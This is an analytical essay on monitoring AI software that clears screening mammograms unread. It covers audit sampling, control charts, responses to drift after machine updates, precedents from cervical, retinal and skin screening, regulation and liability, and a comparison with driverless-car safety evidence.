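A processing update can suddenly shift an AI's scores. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an update to the mammography machines, hardly visible to the human eye, multiplied an AI's recalls by about four. The AI was Mia, and the exams were from Aberdeen, before the GEMINI trial. The monthly figures suggest a rise closer to threefold, from 8–13% of exams flagged each month before the update to 24–39% afterwards. The AI had not changed, and the first human reader's performance hardly changed.

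The solution was to set a separate threshold for each version of the machine software, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new, on Mia's scale from 0 to 1. The machines were all the same model but received the update on different dates, so a single threshold for the whole service would have been wrong for some of them.

Aberdeen's drift was at least easy to notice, because staff swamped with flags soon complain. Drift in the other direction is more dangerous. If a service applied the 0.43 threshold to a machine still running the old software, Mia would flag fewer women and miss more cancers. The drift would be harder to notice because readers' workload would fall, as the programme had hoped.

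Such mismatches could easily happen in Britain. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography systems in 2023 and early 2024. They found seven models, each with between two and seven software versions in use. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%. Each of the five centres with Fujifilm machines had its own processing settings. Manufacturers' notes on updates are not always complete, and services sometimes can't reverse an update that turns out to worsen the AI's performance. The audit didn't measure the effect on AI scores, so some of the variation may be harmless.

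The images available for developing AI can also be badly out of date. In the dataset described in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, 46% of the exams came from a single software configuration of the Lorad Selenia, an older Hologic machine. That model isn't among the seven in the national audit.

Products will probably differ in how well they handle updates to imaging software. In a study of breast ultrasound, *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, some models did well after an update and others did poorly. GEMINI avoided the problem by pausing all changes to the mammography machines while it ran. The vendor recommended recalibrating Mia first, but de Vries and colleagues didn't have the time or the approvals to do so. A permanent programme can't stop all changes to its equipment, and it will face the same delays whenever a threshold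 needs changing.

### The reader was also the measuring instrument

The London researchers knew that 11.3% was too high because a person was reading the same exams and flagging 3.8%. The person's rate also let them see when the mix of women had changed, and they checked the AI's ranking against cancers that people had found. A programme that clears exams unread loses all three checks for those exams.

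To see how well the remaining signals work, take a region that screens 86,000 women a year and lets the AI clear 70% of the exams, or about 60,000. Suppose the AI normally misses 0.5 cancers per 1,000 cleared exams, close to the rate in AITIC, the Spanish trial, so it misses 30 a year. Then suppose a change doubles the number of missed cancers to 60 a year.

The fastest signal is the distribution of the AI's scores, including the share of exams it flags as suspicious. If that share doubled from 5% to 10%, the AI would flag about 100 in 1,000 exams instead of about 50. Chance alone would almost never raise the count from 50 to above 70, so the region would detect the change within a week.

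Scores are only indirect evidence about missed cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian exams. The older version gave 68.1% of the exams a score of 1 to 7, the range that AITIC cleared, and the newer version gave 68.4% a score in that range. But the number of screen-detected cancers in the range fell from 32 to 10. A programme that monitored only the share of exams cleared would not have detected this improvement, or a change of the same size in the other direction.

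The number of cancers found is a more direct measure but too noisy. At the English rate the region finds about 770 a year, and chance moves that total by about 55 in either direction, so the loss of 30 wouldn't stand out.

Interval cancers are the most direct signal, but England needs three years to count them. The region would expect about 260 from one year's exams. Even if all 30 extra misses turned up as interval cancers, the total would be within the range expected by chance. To be sure, the programme would have to pool several years or several regions, and the AI would keep missing cancers in the meantime.

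### What an audit can catch

The programme can fill part of this gap by having people read a sample of the cleared exams. In this region, a 5% random audit means 3,000 exams a year, each read by two people, with follow-up tests for any woman they decide to recall. The audit should find 1.5 missed cancers a year at the normal rate and three after the doubling. The programme could not tell these rates apart from one year's results, because the audit would find three or more in about one year in five even if the AI had not changed.

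The table shows how much auditing it would take. Each row uses the lowest alarm limit that gives a false alarm in fewer than one year in 20.

| Cleared exams audited in a year | Misses expected normally | Misses expected after a doubling | Alarm limit | Chance of an alarm in the year after the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 at random | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 18% |
| 6,000 at random | 3 | 6 | 7 | 39% |
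| 18,000 at random | 9 | 18 | 15 | 79% |
| All 60,000 | 30 | 60 | 40 | Over 99% |
| 3,000 from the higher-scoring cleared exams | 4.2 | 8.4 | 9 | 46% |

Auditors would have to read 18,000 exams, or 30% of the readings that clearing had saved, to have a reasonable chance of catching the doubling within a year. At the 5% audit rate, reading that many would take six years.

Auditing the exams that the AI only just cleared is more efficient, as the last row shows. Of the 107 screen-detected cancers in the lowest-scoring 70% of Hovda and colleagues' Norwegian archive, 86 were in the highest-scoring two-sevenths of that group. Exams in those two-sevenths were 2.8 times as likely to contain a cancer as the average cleared exam, so the same 3,000 audits would find nearly three times as many misses.

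That advantage depends on the software. With the older version of Transpara, exams scored 6 or 7 were only 1.7 times as likely to contain a cancer as the average exam in the 1 to 7 range. Five of the 32 cancers in that range had the lowest possible score. The software might also give an obvious cancer a very low score if the image is damaged or has been processed in a new way. So part of the audit should still be random, and the programme should give more weight to cancers from the groups it sampled less heavily when it estimates its total misses.

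Pooling audits across the country helps more. If England cleared half of its exams and audited 5% of those, it would expect to find 27 misses a year and would probably recognise a doubling within about four months. But if the doubling affected only a tenth of the machines, the national count would rise from 27 to about 30, which is too small a rise to notice. The national team therefore has to sort the results by machine model and software version as well, even though some of those groups will be small.

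As in AITIC, the people reading these exams shouldn't know the AI's verdict. The simplest way to hide it is to mix the audited exams into the ordinary reading lists.

### Control charts

Whoever watches these figures needs a rule for deciding when a change is more than noise. Factories have long used control charts, which plot a measure week by week between two limits, usually set three standard deviations either side of the normal value. If the AI normally flags a share *p* of exams and scores *n* exams a week, the limits are *p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). An AI that scores 1,000 exams a week and normally flags 5% of them would have limits of 2.9% and 7.1%.

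The formula allows only for chance. Weeks also differ because different women attend, so its limits would set off too many false alarms. A programme should widen them using its own records, ideally from several months of silent deployment. It also needs a separate chart for each machine, since Aberdeen's machines changed on different dates. These separate charts are less sensitive. For a machine that takes 200 exams a week, even the basic limits are 0.4% and 9.6%, so the programme might take two or three weeks to notice a doubling from 5% to 10%.

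Slow drift is harder to catch because each week may look normal by itself. Suppose the AI begins to flag 6% of exams instead of 5%. With 1,000 exams a week, an ordinary chart would take about 13 weeks on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum chart is quicker. Each week the programme adds to a running total the amount by which the rate exceeds, say, 5.5%, or subtracts the shortfall, and never lets the total go below zero. An alarm set at 2.5 percentage points would sound after about six weeks, with a similar risk of false alarms.

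Charts work well for scores and flags because these are numerous, but charts are of little use for an audit that finds one or two cancers a year.

### When the AI itself is new

A new version of the software may be better overall and still miss cancers that the old one caught. In the Norwegian comparison, 58 of the 737 screen-detected cancers gained the top score of 10 with the newer Transpara, and 11 lost it. Both radiologists had rated three of those 11 as at least moderately suspicious. Of the ten invasive cancers that lost the top score, six were of the highest grade, compared with nine of the 45 graded cancers that gained it. These numbers are very small, but they give a programme reason to review every cancer that would lose the top score under a new version, as well as the net change.

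American rules let a developer get updates approved in advance. The developer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time, according to the agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA expects the plan to cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and how updates are released. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new application.

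In its *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS breast screening programme*, the UK National Screening Committee prefers periodic, system-wide updates, each evaluated beforehand, to software that keeps learning and may drift. It also distinguishes updates that find roughly the same range of disease from those that find a different range, which require reassessing the benefits and harms. The distinction is sensible, but a programme can apply it only if it compares the types of cancer each version finds.

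Both sets of rules deal with changes to the AI. Neither an approved plan nor a ban on continuous learning would have prevented the surge in Aberdeen, where the AI stayed the same and the mammography machines changed. The screening programme itself therefore has to treat an update to a machine's image processing as seriously as a new version of the AI.

There is also a good reason not to update every site on the same day. In Aberdeen, each machine's recall rate jumped when it got its new software, which made the cause easy to identify. If all the machines had been updated at once, the jump could have been mistaken for a change in the women screened or in the AI.

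Testing a new version requires a large set of recent exams with known outcomes, and clearing exams unread gradually reduces the supply of such exams. The programme's records would contain the cancers that the old version flagged and the interval cancers that surfaced later, but few of the other cancers it missed. Tests on these records would therefore make a new version that also missed those cancers look safe, and would give no credit to one that caught them. The audited exams avoid this problem because people have read them regardless of the score, so the programme should keep them as a test set.

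The external quality-assurance scheme that already tests human readers in the NHS could also provide a quick first check on any AI update. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study that used the scheme to compare two versions of a commercial AI with a large group of readers. But the scheme's test sets contain a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does, and a fixed set of old images can't show how the AI will perform on images from future mammography machines.

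### Settling the response in advance

When an alarm goes off, there will be reasons to wait: the figures may settle down, the vendor may have an explanation, and the readers will be busy. So the programme should fix its responses before it clears the first exam. A plan for the region above might look like this:

| Signal | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Software version recorded in each image file | Any version the programme hasn't tested with this AI | People read that machine's exams until the test is complete |
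| Exams that come back without a score | More than the site's usual daily number | People read those exams, and engineers look for the fault |
| Share of exams cleared, by machine | Outside the control limits, high or low | The local screening director stops clearing on that machine the same day |
| Missed cancers in the audit | Nine in a year among 3,000 higher-scoring cleared exams | The national programme decides within a week whether to stop clearing across the region |
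| A new version of the AI | Every time | Comparison with the old version on recent double-read exams, then silent deployment at each site before use |

The first rule would have caught the Aberdeen update on its first day. It also takes little work to apply, because the image files already record the machine's software version. However, Mackenzie and colleagues warn that these records can contain errors and that each manufacturer stores its processing settings differently.

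The local director should be able to stop the clearing without asking the vendor or the national programme. Only the national programme should be able to restart it, because a mistaken restart could deprive women of an early diagnosis, while an unnecessary stop only adds some reading time. The plan should also say how far back people will re-read exams after an alarm, for example to the last week in which the machine's chart looked normal.

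During a stop, restoring double reading for everything this region clears would add about 2,300 readings a week, or 38 hours of work if each takes a minute. Existing staff could probably absorb that for a few weeks. A year-long stop would add 120,000 readings, or the work of about 20 people, so the programme needs to know how many readers it can call on and whether they have read enough lately to keep their skill.

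The programme can also delay sending results. The AI finishes within minutes, but the letters don't have to go out that day. If the programme held the letters for cleared exams for a week, it could catch a sudden fault before most of the affected women had been told that their mammograms were normal. The delay would not help detect slow drift.

England doesn't yet have a surveillance system for AI in breast screening. One stated aim of EDITH, the large British trial, is to design one for a national roll-out, but the trial's ISRCTN entry doesn't describe how it will work. The trial will record how often the AI fails to process an exam, how long readers spend reading and how large their batches are, all of which could be monitored routinely. Each centre will also run ordinary double reading on randomly chosen clinic days, so if the AI's recall rate jumps while the human readers' rate stays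 the same, the researchers will know that the jump wasn't caused by a change in the women being screened.

A person reads every exam in EDITH, so a monitoring system designed around the trial could come to depend on human readings that wouldn't exist for cleared exams. Many of the mammography machines are likely to receive software updates during the trial, which runs for more than two years at about 30 centres. The researchers could test for this dependence by having one team try to detect the effects of those updates without seeing any human reading of the low-scoring exams. A second team could use the readings to check how long the first team took and what it missed.

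## Where machines already read alone, and what authorities require

Since 1998, some laboratories and clinics have let machines clear medical tests without human review, first for cervical smears, then for eye photographs and most recently for pictures of skin lesions. In each case somebody had to decide how much evidence was enough, usually with far less data than breast screening has now.

### Cervical smears

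In a smear test, a nurse or doctor takes cells from a woman's cervix, and a laboratory screener checks them on a slide for abnormalities. Most slides, like most mammograms, are normal. AutoPap, made by the American company NeoPath, scanned slides and ranked them by how likely they were to be abnormal.

The FDA (1995) first approved NeoPath's AutoPap only for quality control, rechecking slides that people had already called negative. NeoPath then asked to let the machine clear slides by itself. The FDA's expert panel recommended against this in 1996 and called for prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary human review, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. NeoPath ran one on more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports fewer false negatives and false positives than under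 then-current practice.

FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998) gives the terms of the approval. The machine could set aside up to 25% of slides for "no further review", but it had to select at least 15% for a second human review. Laboratories were not allowed to use it on slides they had classed as high-risk. A study of overall accuracy under these terms has the same weakness as AITIC's detection figure, because disease found in the extra reviews can offset disease missed in the cleared slides.

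*How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006) reports that by 2006 the machine, renamed FocalPoint, was clearing about a fifth of slides at Kaiser's laboratories in northern California and at Massachusetts General Hospital. Despite the limit on high-risk slides, some laboratories ran them through the machine too, arguing that the study for a later approval had included them. These laboratories would discuss this only anonymously because they didn't want a surprise visit from the FDA.

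Their reasoning had some merit. If the machine finds more disease than people do, high-risk women have the most to gain from it. At one of these laboratories, a person also read every high-risk slide. But obeying the rule also cost money. At another laboratory, excluding high-risk slides cut the share that nobody read from 23–24% to about 18%. A programme that lets a machine clear mammograms should expect the same pressure to relax its initial exclusions.

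*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports a much better test, a British trial with samples from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. For 48,271 of them, one screener read the slide in the ordinary way and the laboratory also read it with a machine that directed the screener to suspicious areas. The trial counted cases of CIN2 or worse, meaning cancer or precancer serious enough to treat.

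Machine-assisted reading found 8% fewer of these cases (margin of error 5% to 15%). In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the screener the abnormal cells, but the screener did not flag them. Screeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day with the machine but generally found the work more monotonous. Kitchener and colleagues advised against machine-assisted reading.

Kitchener and colleagues reached a different conclusion about slides that nobody read. FocalPoint marked 22% of slides for no further review, and these contained only 3.1% of the detected cases. The trial tested two systems and only FocalPoint could clear slides, so if it handled about half of the paired samples, 3.1% is around 11 cases, which is a small number to rely on. They also calculated that reading the cleared slides by hand would be better value only if the NHS was willing to pay £2,500 for each extra case found.

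The trial therefore provided evidence against giving screeners a machine to work with, and for taking the safest fifth of the slides away from them. This casts doubt on the assumption that keeping a person involved is always safer.

The NHS approved the no-review option in 2011, according to the supplier's announcement in LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011). Public Health England's *Cervical screening* (2013) gave laboratories rules for calibrating and testing the machine, but the agency later withdrew the document because the NHS no longer used the equipment. The NHS probably stopped using it because it now tests samples first for HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, and looks at the cells only if that test is positive. This leaves far fewer normal slides to clear.

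Follow-up data arrived too late to matter much. *A retrospective validation of the FocalPoint GS slide profiler NFR technology* (2019) compared 8,130 Welsh slides that the machine had cleared with 93,473 that people had called negative. Over the next three years, precancers were about half as common in the machine's group, and cancers were about equally common. The comparison favors the machine, because its group contained only the slides it ranked as safest, while the human group included harder ones. A person had also done a quality-control check on every slide, including those the machine cleared.

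Most later products kept a human reader. Hologic (2023), which makes a rival imager, requires a trained person to look at selected fields on every slide, and the FDA reviewed the company's newer AI system as an aid to human review.

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and cause blindness, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people who have it. Human graders look for signs of this damage (retinopathy). In Scotland, software called iGradingM has done the first round of grading since 2011, according to a paper from the UK National Screening Committee (2021). It checks that the photographs are clear and searches for tiny bulges and dots of blood. If it finds none, the patient gets a normal result and nobody looks at the photographs.

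Before adopting the software, Scotland had a study of 6,722 patients from Grampian, the developers' home region. The national screening body wanted to know whether the results would hold elsewhere, so Fleming, Goatman and colleagues ran the software on photographs that people had already graded, from 33,535 patients in Glasgow and Fife (*Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, 2010). It would have cleared 12,185 of the patients, or 36.3%.

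Human graders had wanted faster action for 127 of the cleared patients, such as a referral to a specialist or a return visit in six months. Seven senior ophthalmologists regraded these patients' photographs, mixed with 40 control images. At least five of the seven agreed that 37 patients needed faster action. They agreed that 63 did not and reached no consensus on the other 27. All seven gave the same grade in only 20 of the 127 cases.

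The software's error rate was therefore about 3 per 1,000 cleared patients, or 5 per 1,000 counting all the disputed cases. The type of error probably mattered more than the rate. The software caught all 697 patients whose retinopathy outside the centre of the retina was worse than mild, including all 193 with the most dangerous kind. Of the 37 patients it missed, 31 had signs of damage near the centre that called for a referral. Fleming and colleagues cite another Scottish study in which only 13.2% of such patients later had laser treatment. At that rate, about four of the 31 would have needed it, and their next photograph would normally have been a year later.

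In the audit, Fleming and colleagues conclude that the software worked equally well for white, Asian and Afro-Caribbean patients, but only 16 of the Afro-Caribbean patients needed faster action. The software caught all 16, but by the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a true miss rate of nearly a fifth.

The software also had a fault that happened to be safe. Dirt inside a camera can look like a dot of blood, and such artefacts affected eight of the ten cameras. The software therefore sent people more photographs than necessary, much as the AI in Aberdeen did with mammograms.

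Scotland also had a rough estimate of the trade-off. *Cost-effectiveness of implementing automated grading* estimated that the automated system would find 5,560 of the country's 6,400 referable cases a year, compared with 5,610 for human graders, and would save £201,600, or about £4,000 for each additional case missed.

The software now clears about 40% of patients, according to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020). It is tested twice a year on up to 100 images, using the same test as for human graders. The test should reveal a gross fault, but 100 images are far too few to show that misses have doubled from 3 to 6 per 1,000. The programme also checks its results continuously, which is a better safeguard if the samples are large enough.

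Despite Scotland's experience, people still do the grading in the rest of the UK. *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) states that the UK National Screening Committee does not currently recommend automated grading, but the committee opened a consultation on new evidence in May. The case for change includes *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), a large English evaluation that found high sensitivity for medium- and high-risk disease and similar performance across population groups.

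The United States went further and let software give the whole result. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which reads retinal photographs in ordinary primary care clinics and recommends either seeing an eye specialist or coming back in a year. Before the trial, the company set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Among 900 patients at ten clinics, the device reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The sensitivity estimate passed its target, but the lower end of its confidence interval, at about 82%, did not.

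A device that misses one in eight patients with the disease may still be worth using if those patients would otherwise have had no eye examination, as is common in the United States. Two people already read each mammogram in a breast screening programme, so the same sensitivity would be much harder to defend there.

Eye disease is also easier to verify. In the IDx-DR trial, patients also had more detailed photographs and scans, which an independent reading centre graded, so researchers could find out straight away what the software had missed. Mammography trials have no equally quick and complete check.

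### Skin lesions

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions in people whose GP suspects cancer. Some NHS hospitals let it discharge patients with benign-looking lesions. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, accepted its use for three years while services collect more evidence. NICE wanted to know more about how accurate DERM is compared with dermatologists who review photographs remotely, how it affects specialists' workload, and how well it performs on black and brown skin.

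The main dispute is over the "second read", in which a dermatologist checks the lesions that DERM has classified as benign. This check takes up much of the time that the software is supposed to save, but without it nobody would notice a missed melanoma until the patient came back.

Both sides have a point. A service could keep the second read until it has checked enough benign results to set an upper bound on the miss rate, then check only a random sample. As in mammography, the people checking shouldn't know what the software decided.

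NICE's approach of approving use for a fixed period while evidence comes in would be riskier for mammography. Patients can often see a missed skin cancer and already have a reason to watch it, but a missed breast cancer may give no sign for two years. Most of a three-year trial period could therefore pass before the first useful results.

### How mammography compares

The table lists the smear and eye results alongside those of AITIC, the Spanish trial of AI-cleared mammograms. The last column gives missed cases as a share of the cases that people found or, for MAVARIC, the cases that either reading method found.

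| | Tests cleared with no human reading | What counts as a miss | Share of cases in the cleared tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical smears, MAVARIC | 22% | Precancer or cancer | 3.1% |
| Diabetic eye photographs, Scotland | 36% | Eye damage needing a specialist | 1.9% |
| Mammograms, AITIC | 64% | Breast cancer | 5.6% |

AITIC cleared a much larger share of its exams than Scotland or the NHS smear programme did, and it missed a larger share of a more dangerous disease. Scotland and the smear programme accepted removing readers on a smaller scale, for conditions that usually leave time to catch a missed case later. They are good precedents for comparing machine and human results on the same tests and then examining every disagreement, but not for clearing two-thirds of mammograms.

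A lower threshold would bring mammography closer to the two precedents. In the Norwegian archive, clearing the lowest-scoring half of exams would have missed 0.4% of screen-detected cancers. That is better than either precedent, but the exams were old and the threshold was chosen afterwards.

### Rules that better evidence could change, and rules that it couldn't

Under the US Mammography Quality Standards Act, a specially qualified physician must interpret each mammogram, and the report must carry that physician's name. An American clinic could not copy AITIC unless the government changed this rule, whatever the trial results and even if the FDA judged the software better than any radiologist.

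The rule can't ensure that the physician who signs a report has looked at the exam carefully. A physician who glances for five seconds at every exam the AI has called normal would probably comply. Readers in the Nottingham experiment failed to catch many of the AI's misses, so a rushed signature might protect women very little while hiding that the software had in effect decided.

The European Union's AI Act is a weaker barrier. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which will include much medical AI, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act does not require a person to check every result. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces in a crowd to a list, it generally requires two people to confirm a match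 before anyone acts on it. It has no similar requirement for medical images.

A programme that cleared exams without a human reading them could therefore argue that it complied if named staff watched the control charts, audited a sample and had the power to switch the software off. No court has tested this argument, and the duty will not apply to medical devices before August 2027.

EU data protection law could be the bigger obstacle. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing, with exceptions that are narrower for health data. A normal result that delays a cancer diagnosis has a significant effect, though lawyers could dispute whether sending a normal result is a "decision". A programme might need each woman's explicit consent or a specific national law.

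Other positions depend on evidence and could change with it. The European Commission's advice to keep two readers rests on very low-certainty evidence, so a few good trials could reverse it. NHS guidance makes double reading mandatory in Britain, but the NHS can rewrite that guidance. The UK National Screening Committee has not recommended replacing a breast screening reader with AI, and EDITH is meant to supply the evidence for that decision.

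The European Society of Breast Imaging's position, set out by Schiaffino and colleagues, is that AI is an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may overrule without explaining why in the report. This is hard to reconcile with their call for rigorous surveillance of any programme that uses AI. If radiologists don't record why they dismissed a correct flag, reviewers can't tell whether the mark was misplaced, the tumour was faint, or the radiologist simply distrusted the AI. Warren and colleagues could explain many of the dismissed cancers in their study only because they went back and checked where the AI's marks were. Radiologists could record their reason as a short code, which would take a few seconds.

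### What researchers want to see first

Lee (2025), in *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening*, names better cancer detection, fewer recalls and a more efficient workflow as the goals of using AI. These goals call for different tests, because a programme that aims to find more cancers needs to show that detection improves, while one that aims to save work needs to show how much detection it loses.

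Researchers often blur this distinction. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis exams, in which the proposed workflow would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The editorial describes the AI as the first reader and a radiologist as the second reader for high-risk exams only. This makes the AI sound like part of a team, but a 70% saving would leave at least 40% of the exams unread by any person, or 70% if two people read the rest. If one person still read every exam, the saving could not exceed 50%.

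The 2.7% is also higher than the 1.8% in Hovda and colleagues' archive of ordinary Norwegian mammograms, where clearing 70% of exams would have saved the same share of readings. The comparison is loose because the software and the exams differed, but it fits AITIC's higher loss rate for tomosynthesis and is another reason to approve each imaging technique separately.

The most common complaint about the existing evidence is that it mostly measures the software's performance, not what happened to patients. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a systematic review, reaches this conclusion and cites a proposal to judge AI by interval cancers instead. It also finds that many studies used small samples or sets with far more cancers than ordinary screening.

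Schiaffino and colleagues use a four-phase World Health Organization scale of evidence that runs from feasibility to durability. The last phase requires continuous surveillance of a product in use, and they think strong recommendations should wait until a product reaches it. This is sensible for a professional society, but it can't be a condition for letting AI start clearing exams, because nobody can collect surveillance data on AI-cleared exams until some programme has them. A programme could avoid this problem with a long silent deployment.

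*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* has the most demanding list of the evidence needed: a second randomised trial in another health system, long-term follow-up for interval cancers and deaths, and prospective tests across breast density and ethnicity. It also gives a good reason to test locally, because software that does very well on average could still miss many cancers in a particular programme. When the reviewers pooled studies of AI reading alone, the chance that the software would score an exam with cancer above one without averaged 89%, but in a new setting the figure could plausibly fall between 73% and 96%. Neither the year of publication nor the study design explained the spread.

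The review states that interval cancers are still awaited in every trial, which overlooks MASAI's results. Its request for data on deaths would be too demanding as a condition for removing a reader, because breast cancer deaths take many years to accumulate, and by then the programme would have replaced the software several times. None of the earlier cases met such a standard. Scotland did not wait for data on blindness, nor did the NHS wait for data on cervical cancer deaths. Data on interval cancers, grouped by aggressiveness, are available much sooner and are a close enough measure of the harm that matters.

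These proposals mostly name kinds of study. They give less guidance on how many visible cancers a programme should accept in exams that nobody reads, a number it would have to defend in public. MAVARIC and the Scottish cost study at least gave a basis for debating that number, because each reported the saving and the missed cases together.

### What women say they want

Surveys suggest that few women would choose to have no human reader. In a 2025 study by Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, about 4% of the 518 American patients surveyed accepted AI reading a mammogram alone, while 71% preferred it as a second reader alongside a radiologist. Women in earlier Dutch research also mostly opposed leaving out the radiologist.

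These answers deserve weight, but the question was hypothetical and usually came without figures for what each option would miss or how long women would wait. The answers also don't show what people do when a machine is already in use. Titus describes many complaints to Kaiser from women who had seen advertisements for a newer kind of smear slide and wanted to know why the laboratory didn't use it. The laboratory's medical director told her that he got about two calls a day himself and that many more were handled before they reached him. The article mentions no complaints that a machine was clearing a fifth of the slides.

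Women may not have minded machines reading smears alone, or they may not have known about it. DynaLIFEDX's *Gynecological Cytology Automated Screening Device* (2010) shows that when a laboratory in Alberta began releasing about 20% of smears with no human review, it sent the notice to doctors and health managers. A screening programme should tell women directly and offer a human reading to those who want one. The share who accept would be better evidence of women's preferences than another survey. EDITH already lets women opt out of AI, so it could publish this figure well before its main results.

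### Who is liable for a missed cancer

Missing a cancer isn't necessarily negligent. In England, a court would ask whether a responsible body of professionals might have read the mammogram the same way. The woman would usually sue the NHS trust rather than the individual reader. The law has to allow for human error because it is so common. Relias Media's *Automated Pap screening might lower liability risk* puts the false-negative rate for smears at up to 20%, even with a skilled and diligent screener.

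If nobody read the exam, a court would have no reading to judge, so it would instead examine the decisions of the people who chose the software, set its threshold and monitored its results. A programme would have a reasonable defence if it had set a limit on missed cancers in advance and stopped when it reached that limit, but not if it had ignored a jump in the share of exams from a new machine that the software cleared.

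The software's maker may be liable too. A new EU directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defect can claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence. She would still have to show that the software was defective, which is difficult when everyone agreed beforehand that it would miss some cancers. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has argued that the maker of a device that decides by itself should accept liability for its errors, and his company took out malpractice insurance. Screening programmes could ask for the same in their contracts. A vendor's willingness to agree would also be evidence about the product, since the vendor knows its weaknesses best.

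The threat of lawsuits can make evidence harder to get. David Wilbur, who directed cytopathology at Massachusetts General Hospital, told Titus that he wanted one of the big commercial laboratories to publish its results from a million computer-assisted smears, but he didn't expect any to do so. If a laboratory announced that it was right 98% of the time, he said, lawyers would ask it to "tell us which two percent you got wrong".

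Mammography programmes will face the same problem when they audit cleared exams, because every cancer the audit finds late could lead to a legal claim. Keeping the results secret would protect the programme in the short run but leave other programmes to discover the same blind spot. Governments could reduce the conflict by compensating women for visible cancers missed in unread exams without requiring proof of fault, provided the programme tells each woman what happened and publishes the case without her name. With perhaps 25 such cases a year in England, the cost should be small compared with the reading time saved.

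## Driverless cars and automated benefit decisions

Car companies have taken the safety driver out of robotaxis in several American cities. The evidence for doing so is now strong for one company and thin for the others. From 2013 to 2015, the state of Michigan let a computer system accuse people of benefit fraud without staff reviewing the cases. The state later reversed most of the accusations.

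### What the safety driver did

While a company develops a driverless car, a trained safety driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. If the driver intervenes, engineers estimate whether the car would otherwise have crashed. The safety driver both prevents crashes and helps show how safe the car would be alone, much as a human reader who scores the same mammograms as an AI both catches its errors and helps measure them. The evidence from safety drivers has the same weakness as a simulation on archived exams, because both rely on an estimate of what would have happened next.

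A safety driver can also stop paying attention. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone.

### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the number of death-free miles needed for a confidence level *C* is *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*). At the American death rate, 95% confidence requires 275 million miles. This calculation is the rule of three, with miles counted instead of mammograms.

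| What the company wants to show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if the cars are really 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

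A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove by test-driving that its cars were safe before the public used them.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply on an engineering mailing list, objects that the calculation treats mileage as the only thing known about a car. How much a safe record proves depends on how confident the company could justifiably be before the driving began. Waymo (2023) cites two sources of such confidence: reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well its software avoids collisions.

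Waymo removed its safety drivers gradually. Its cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel in 2020, and 20.9 million in 2024. In their first million driverless miles, they had two collisions serious enough for a police report, compared with about four per million miles for human drivers. But with only two collisions, the true rate could have been as high as seven. Waymo therefore removed the drivers before it had the statistics to show this was safe, and collected those statistics on public roads.

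By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's first distance. That distance only counts as proof if nobody died, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Federal reports contain no fatal crash of a driverless car up to the end of 2024, but Waymo's later figures combine deaths and serious injuries.

### Waymo against which human?

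Injuries are common enough to allow a comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. The table gives Waymo's own count of crashes in which anybody was hurt, whoever was at fault, next to its estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
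| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Hitting a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

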